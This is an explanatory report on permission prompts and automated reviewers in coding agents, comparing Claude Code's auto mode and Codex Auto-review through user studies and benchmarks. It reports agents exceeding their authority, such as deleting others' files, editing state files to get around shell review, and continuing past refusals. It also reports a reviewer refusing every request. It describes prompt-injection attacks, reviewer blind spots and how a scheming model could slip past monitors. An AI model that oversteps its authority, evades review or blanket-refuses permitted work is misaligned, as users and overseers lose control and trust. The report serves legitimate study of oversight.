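Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. In the earlier example with 20 dangerous actions among 10,000, a perfect checker would approve 99.8%. Someone who refuses 3% refuses 300 actions, at most 20 of them dangerous, so most of those refusals must have another reason.

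Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions, and takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Rejecting one is also an ordinary part of the work, since the user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change.

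Many users had set up rules that left few actions needing a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like `python *`, which have nearly the same effect. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed any command; if they are percentages of those with rules, about a quarter of all users had done so.

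A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### One dangerous command in each session

To test whether people notice danger in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

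The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures by subtraction. For example, subtracting those 6 from the testers' 143 refusals leaves 137 commands that both stopped.

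| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the person alone, but only 0.6 points more than the reviewer alone.

The person's contribution is this small partly because people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. People refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of 6. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the study used, so the 116 misses could be repetitions of a few commands that looked harmless.

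Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who must approve many requests. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through them quickly, which could explain some of the decline. But fatigue within a session cannot be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

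### How far the result reaches

Anthropic makes the reviewer that did so well and published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, which is a reason to want a replication. Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The test environment is a more serious limitation, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 82% were more willing to approve an action in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably refuse more than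 13.6%.

On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent that oversteps its authority usually proposes something that looks like part of the task, which is harder to spot. To match the automated reviewer, developers would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. The test environment could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

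Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people always read carefully or many do so occasionally. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to give up manual mode. Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that automated review is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action themselves. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

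The published counts also give only miss rates, 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the reviewer, so they do not show how many harmless actions either would have stopped.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not measure the risk of an ordinary session, because only flagged sessions were included. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

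A week after publishing these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Later versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, though users can switch back.

### How developers decide

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

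Even careful readers rarely work out everything a command will do. They rely on cues:

- 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
- 64% look more closely when a request is unexpected.
- 67% are less likely to approve something that does not fit the task.
- 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant administrator rights.

These habits are sensible and should help with a command that plainly deletes something. They help much less when a harmful action looks routine, such as running a setup script or a test command whose effects depend on code the developer has not read.

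A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that reading every request would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having a deadline in three hours and not intending to read anything before then.

Users also cannot see much of what an agent does. Of the 115 respondents, 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee could not tell what the main agent's helper agents were doing. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The developer could not tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

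Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

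Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers can read finished code at leisure and return to it, but to review an action they have to predict its effect in the middle of other work, and that effect may never appear in the code.

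Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them. This suggests that telling developers about accidents like the one at PocketOS will not be enough to make them read prompts, though it does not show that awareness makes people careless.

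The survey also helps explain why users reject so many plans and so few actions. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. People seem to supervise mainly to keep the work on track, and they can judge that much better from a plan than from a shell command.

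Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. Approving without close review can also be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had already set rules that approve routine actions automatically.

### What a better prompt could show

The two research groups propose similar changes. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether an action can be undone, and how, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. Wu and colleagues want a preview of the files and resources that an action will change, much like the list of changes in YoloFS. They also suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, and that developers be able to roll back actions as well as code.

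Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have clicked "allow" out of fatigue. They also want developers to be able to refuse a whole approach, such as anything that needs a password, as well as a single action, such as reading the password file. In Claude Code, a developer can explain a broader refusal like this in a comment when rejecting an action, but the comment is only an instruction to the model, and the harness does not turn it into a rule.

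*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more informative prompts lead to better decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look right, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

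Each of 80 volunteers used one of four kinds of prompt to judge six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
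| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement.

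The volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the poorest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary work, but their experiment did not test this. Wu and colleagues only hypothesise that review weakens as requests accumulate. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured whether a more informative prompt would prevent that drop.

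Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the experiment, 50 short prompts would take about 14 minutes and 50 of the most informative ones about 28. A developer might accept that for a few consequential actions but is unlikely to for every command. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, asking the user about risky ones and forbidding some outright. Either an automated reviewer or rules that users write in advance must then sort the actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares both approaches with individual prompts.

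## Automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. In both, an automated reviewer takes the developer's place. The companies differ on which calls need review and what the reviewer may read.

### How a tool call passes through auto mode

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history, and it can exist on the developer's computer, on a shared server, or both. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those that match a pattern and asks to delete them. Anthropic took this example from its internal log. The harness deals with each call in a fixed order:

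1. It applies the permission rules that the user or organisation has written. Auto mode suspends rules as broad as `python *`, which would let nearly anything past the reviewer, and keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and undo such edits with git. A few sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
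3. It sends almost everything else to the reviewer: shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project, the launch of helper agents. The reviewer first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If that fast filter flags the call, the reviewer reads the same material again, reasons about it step by step and decides.

Auto mode is designed to block the branch deletion. The developer may have meant only the local copies, and the deletion is hard to reverse.

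The reviewer works from a long list of block rules. By default, these cover releasing software to customers, overwriting shared history, printing live passwords, and destroying a data store that the agent did not create and the user did not name. As written, that last rule covers the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic also instructs the reviewer to judge a command by what it does, not how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer should assess the script. This is meant to address the weakness that Zhong and colleagues found in filters that only examine a command's text.

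A separate scan looks for prompt injections in the web pages and files the agent opens and in the command output it receives. If the scan finds any, it adds a warning, which the agent reads together with the suspicious text.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and most of the tool results.

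Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because an agent can persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removed the tool results because they can contain prompt injections, which cannot hijack a reviewer that never reads them. The reviewer can often judge an action without the results. For example, if the agent tries to send a password file to an unknown address, what prompted the attempt makes little difference.

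Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and results, but the reviewer then did worse on a test set of real overreach. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer sees the same command whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up.

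According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer treats limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review", as a reason to block an action, and the agent cannot lift them by deciding for itself that the condition has been met. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" is this kind of instruction. But the reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time, so compaction can hide them from the reviewer as well as the agent. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a permission rule that refuses the action.

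Helper agents need extra checks because they get their instructions from the main agent, and these look to a reviewer like a user's request. The reviewer therefore examines the assignment before the helper starts, each risky action while it works, and its work and report when it finishes.

### What happens after a block

When an action is blocked, the agent is told which rule applied and continues working, with an instruction to find a safer route rather than a way around the block. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry. A developer who did want the action can say so, but has to name whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) clears the block only if the developer also names the branch.

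Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the developer gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Developers cannot change either limit.

Scripted runs usually have no user to prompt. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the threshold. The current documentation describes a weaker response, in which the blocked action still does not run but the agent keeps working. The agent can therefore keep trying to cross a boundary, and there may be no one watching.

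### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox. In the usual configuration, the agent can read files, edit its working folder and run local commands there, but it has no network access. *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, says the reviewer acts only when the agent asks for something that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as network access, a file outside the folder, a new website or certain outside tools. Turning on the reviewer changes who answers those requests but doesn't change the sandbox.

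Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent carried on in a safer way. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

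Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times instead of three, so the reduction is 240-fold, in line with the company's general figure of roughly 200. The illustration measures convenience, but it does not show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused, or whether the 7 denied ones were dangerous. The proportions also depend on the sandbox, since a tighter one sends more requests to the reviewer.

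The Codex reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. It gets everything except the agent's hidden reasoning, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the tool calls and their results. It can also run read-only checks, though it seldom does, so it could in principle find out who owns job abc123. But this wider access also exposes it to the agent's justifications and to any text an attacker has planted in the results.

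The two products also differ in what they leave unreviewed. Claude Code's reviewer never checks ordinary file edits in the project, but it does check a shell command that would discard unsaved work there, and it receives information from the harness about whether any unsaved work exists. In Codex, a similar command can run without review if the sandbox permits it and no rule forbids it.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry. The retry also goes through the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

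### What an organisation can configure

In Claude Code, an organisation can adjust four lists, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide:

- trusted locations, meaning the code repositories, internet domains and storage that count as the organisation's own
- block rules, which an exception or a specific request from the user can override
- exceptions to those block rules
- absolute prohibitions, which nothing in auto mode can override

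By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories connected to it. It therefore treats copying a file to the company's own storage as a leak until somebody adds that storage to the trusted list. The built-in absolute prohibition is against sending code, secrets or other data to untrusted places. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

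Administrators can easily make two mistakes with these rules. The first is putting a rule that must bind everyone in the organisation's ordinary block list, where a developer's personal exceptions can override it. The second is deleting the default rules by accident. A new list replaces the built-in one unless it contains a special marker that keeps the old entries, so an administrator who adds a single block rule without the marker removes all the defaults. Anthropic made the reviewer ignore exceptions stored in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could bring its own permissions.

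All four lists are written in ordinary sentences, which the reviewing model interprets. The harness enforces the model's verdict, but even an "absolute" prohibition depends on the model recognising that a command falls under it. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends permission rules, which the harness checks before the reviewer runs.

In Codex, a company can replace the part of the reviewer's policy that covers the company's own environment, and the replacement takes precedence over an individual user's policy. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises companies to fix the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI follows this advice. Administrators keep the agent in the sandbox, list the internet addresses it may and may not reach, and require approval for unfamiliar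 ones. A few read-only commands may run outside the sandbox. Employees cannot override the administrators' requirements. Logs record the prompts, approvals and results.

### What the makers measured

| Maker's test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary tool calls by employees | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Anthropic: real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
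| OpenAI: real requests to leave the sandbox | Not reported | 99.1% approved |
| OpenAI: synthetic overreach | Not reported | 90.3% blocked |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections | Not reported | 99.3% blocked |

According to Anthropic's figures, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, or 850 of the 10,000. The second stage of review released about 810 of those, but it also released some of the dangerous calls, which raised the miss rate on real overreach from 6.6% to 17%.

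That 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's sampling may also make the reviewer look better than it is, because the cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is therefore not included.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

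OpenAI's 90.3% is hard to compare with the 83% that Anthropic's reviewer caught, because OpenAI invented its cases and Anthropic collected real ones. For the 99.1%, Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so this figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would approve, not that its approvals are right. The 99.3% covers injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

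Anthropic also points to Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, where about 10% of sessions contain at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work", but these could equally be false blocks. If errors are independent and the false-block rate is 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

Only Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions measures harm in real work. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

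Besides users choosing their own mode, another problem is that Anthropic does not say whether a blocked attempt can itself get a session flagged. If it can, the auto-mode group contains many sessions in which the agent's attempt was blocked and nothing happened, and that alone would make the group's percentage look low.

### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic paid for two outside tests. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had not seen some of the attacks. Among those, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples.

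Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The zero is less impressive as a result for auto mode because the models resisted nearly every attack even without a reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is better evidence of what a reviewer can add. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in either company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

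Attacks can still succeed despite the result of zero in 720. On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published that result, Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* relays these rates and Rehberger's warning that such small samples do not give a general success rate. They do show that a fixed set of scenarios measures resistance to the attacks it contains, not to new ones.

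### When the request leaves out its limits

Most overreach involves no attacker. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests auto mode on ordinary requests that are clear about the goal but vague about its limits. Its 128 system administration tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and clearing out old branches and leftover files from experiments. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of those that went beyond what the user had authorised, 81% went ahead.

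Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the reviewer. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded its state. Auto mode was built on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell.

The reviewer did little better on the 160 actions it did see. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so it did about as well as blocking at random.

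Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Ji and colleagues had relied on labels from a language model. Yang and colleagues used answer keys that a program can check, and counted only actions that reached a reviewer. The reviewers approved these shares of the actions outside the user's authority:

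- Claude Code: 13 of 24 (54%)
- Qwen Code: 28 of 35 (80%)
- Codex: 78 of 84 (93%)

Again, none of the reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Comparisons of their block rates should also account for the number of attempts, because Claude Code's agent attempted far fewer unauthorised actions. It left unauthorised changes in 13 of its 128 tasks, compared with 24 for Qwen Code and 54 for Codex.

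To test whether a better model would reduce misses, Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger model from each company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 for Codex and from 25 to 26 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its reviewer gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

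Extra information did not reduce misses either. The researchers gave nine models the same instructions and measured a combined miss rate of 58%. The rate was 62% when they included the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% when they also added the owner and status of whatever the action would affect.

This is because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent this. Even a reviewer that knew a file belonged to a colleague would have had no reason to think it was off limits.

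Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request stating the missing limits. For example, one such sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the test environment that belong to alex and to the login component. The reviewers then judged the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | Unauthorised actions approved: limits stated | Acceptable actions blocked: original request | Acceptable actions blocked: limits stated |
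|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ from those in the live runs because the reviewers are inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The drop after the limits were added is much larger than this variation. Both error rates also fell together, which is unusual.

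Stating the limits had an even larger effect on the agents. When they ran the 128 tasks again, none of the three proposed an unauthorised action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Telling the agent in advance what it may touch could therefore prevent most of the apparent review failures on this benchmark.

To defend against prompt injections, Anthropic does not show results to Claude Code's reviewer, so the reviewer cannot check who owns a job identified only by a number. In the common test, with the limits stated, reviewers missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they could not see earlier results and 4% when they could. This gap appeared only when the limits were stated.

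Codex has a different weakness. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, and it sometimes approves actions that it has rated as poorly authorised. In one run with the user's limits stated, it gave that rating to 76 of the 84 actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

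The sentences came from the answer keys, so they contained every limit that mattered. A real user would have to think of these limits beforehand, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken ones. They suggest that an agent should ask when its authority is unclear, but they did not measure how often this would happen. If the agent asked about every vague request, its questions would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

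### Why 89% and 54% can both be true

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the same kind of reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands. The danger was clear from the commands themselves, so a reviewer could reject them without knowing what the user wanted. The unauthorised actions in AmPermBench, however, look just like authorised ones. For example, the command that deletes a colleague's file differs from the one that deletes the user's own file only in the name.

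The reviewer missed 11% of the commands Anthropic chose to be obvious and 54% of the tasks Ji and colleagues chose to be ambiguous. Ordinary work includes both kinds, so neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary work. The 17% miss rate on real overreach falls between them, about where one would expect for a mixture, though the samples are too different to prove that this explains it.

### Blocks that are not decisions

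In October, Jing, Chen and colleagues tested whether reviewers base their decisions on authorisation at all (*Same Operation, Different Permission*, 2026). They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a refund, and four sets of circumstances. The operation was permitted in two and forbidden in the other two, for example because someone had withdrawn permission. A reviewer that blocked every refund as risky would get half the refund cases wrong.

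They tested eight reviewers on 160 of these cases, though not Claude Code's or Codex's. Two judged every case correctly: a mid-sized open model from the Qwen family and Safeguard, an open model that OpenAI released for applying written policies. This fits the findings of Yang and colleagues, because the text given to the reviewers always included the evidence about permission. At the other extreme, a filter trained to detect offensive or dangerous text allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because an operation such as an unauthorised refund contains no such text.

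The study also distinguishes refusals from operations blocked because the reviewer's answer was unreadable. One small model, asked for a detailed structured answer, let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 of those cases its answer was so badly formatted that the software couldn't read it and blocked the operation by default. It approved only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced its output into a valid format, it still let no forbidden operation through and approved 71 of the permitted ones.

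Claude Opus 5.5's apparent success in the test by Yang and colleagues was misleading in the same way. Blocking by default is sensible when a reviewer fails, but a developer who counts only blocked attacks could conclude that a broken reviewer is just strict.

Adding a second reviewer can also block many permitted requests for little gain in safety. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software, the Qwen model wrongly approved one request and correctly approved 757 of the 767 permitted ones. Requiring approval from Safeguard as well eliminated the one wrong approval, but also 171 of the correct ones. That tradeoff might be acceptable for bank transfers, but in other settings, people who run into that many false refusals may well turn the reviewers off.

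### What the makers rule out, and where auto mode has spread

Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that they do not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees.

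They also rule out relying on the reviewer against a model that is scheming, or strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. Anthropic is slightly more hopeful. Because its reviewer ignores what the agent writes about its motives, a dishonest explanation doesn't help the agent if the action itself breaks a rule. For actions that look innocent, both companies point to separate monitoring of the model's reasoning.

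OpenAI has been more cautious about defaults. Its May 2026 documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer in Codex, with Auto-review as an option. Claude Code now defaults to auto mode for interactive sessions, except in organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law. Scripted runs start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, and in that mode the harness denies any call that needs approval and has not received it.

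On 22 October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. It said it had used the findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But the published figures come from Claude Code alone, where the work is programming and git can undo many mistakes, so they don't show how well a reviewer judges an email or a calendar change.

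## Rules that users write in advance

A developer can write a rule like `git log *` because they know what the command does. Someone who asks an assistant to sort the mail and book a taxi usually doesn't know which tools it will call, and the tools' names would mean little to them. But they know whether they want it to spend money without asking. Consequence rules let that person choose "allow", "ask" or "never" once for each kind of effect, such as spending, sending, deleting or reading private data. Software then applies that choice to every tool with that effect.

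Some products already offer a simpler version. According to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025), Windows 11 users decide for each agent whether it may always read six personal folders, must ask every time, or may never read them. Anthropic lets an organisation allow Claude to search a connected email account but not send from it. Each setting covers only one set of folders or one service, so a person with ten connected services has to make the same decision ten times. A single rule such as "Never delete anything" would cover all ten, and would spare the person prompts without giving the agent more freedom.

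### From a rule to a tool call

Ting Yan built and tested such a system in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and an outside service and sees every tool call before the service does:

1. When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads the name, description and expected inputs of each tool. It labels the tool by what it can do, what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
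2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks up the rules that match its labels. If several match, the strictest applies. If a tool buys a ticket and emails it to a friend, for example, "never" for sending overrides "allow" for spending.
3. The proxy forwards the call, blocks it or asks the person. It also asks when no rule matches, when the model's labels are unusable, or when the model reports low confidence in them.

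*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends the same principle for agent software in general. No later step should be able to turn a refusal or an "ask" into an "allow", and developers should test every combination of settings to confirm this. The harness it describes passes its tests on this point but does not yet meet a related requirement, that it settle refusals before consulting anything else.

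The labels are the weak part of Yan's system. Three people labelled 120 tools by hand, and 20 of these were used to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model exactly matched the people's full set of action labels for 69.0% of tools and got the main action right for 90.0%. Many of these tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, so the model might do better on ordinary ones.

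In a simulation of "never" rules, these errors caused the rules to let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and to stop 4% of those they should have let through. Asking the person about low-confidence labels reduced the share wrongly let through from 14% to 11%, but raised the share wrongly stopped from 4% to 7%. Asking could hardly have helped more, because the model reported low confidence for only 3 of the 120 tools. Yet when it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels on different runs.

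The labels also describe the tool rather than the particular call. A tool that runs any shell command gets the same labels whether the agent is listing a folder or erasing it, so a rule has to treat both alike. A tool's maker also writes its description, which could be misleading. Yan did not test deliberately deceptive descriptions and does not consider the labelling reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

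### An assistant's day with 18 actions

To find out how people use such rules, Yan recruited Americans who did not work in the software industry. The 113 participants in the analysis supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

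One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set one rule each for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private data. The experiment used fixed labels that Yan had checked, so labelling errors could not affect the results.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
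|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approval of every action remained statistically significant. The rules rarely interfered with the tasks, since "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 necessary actions.

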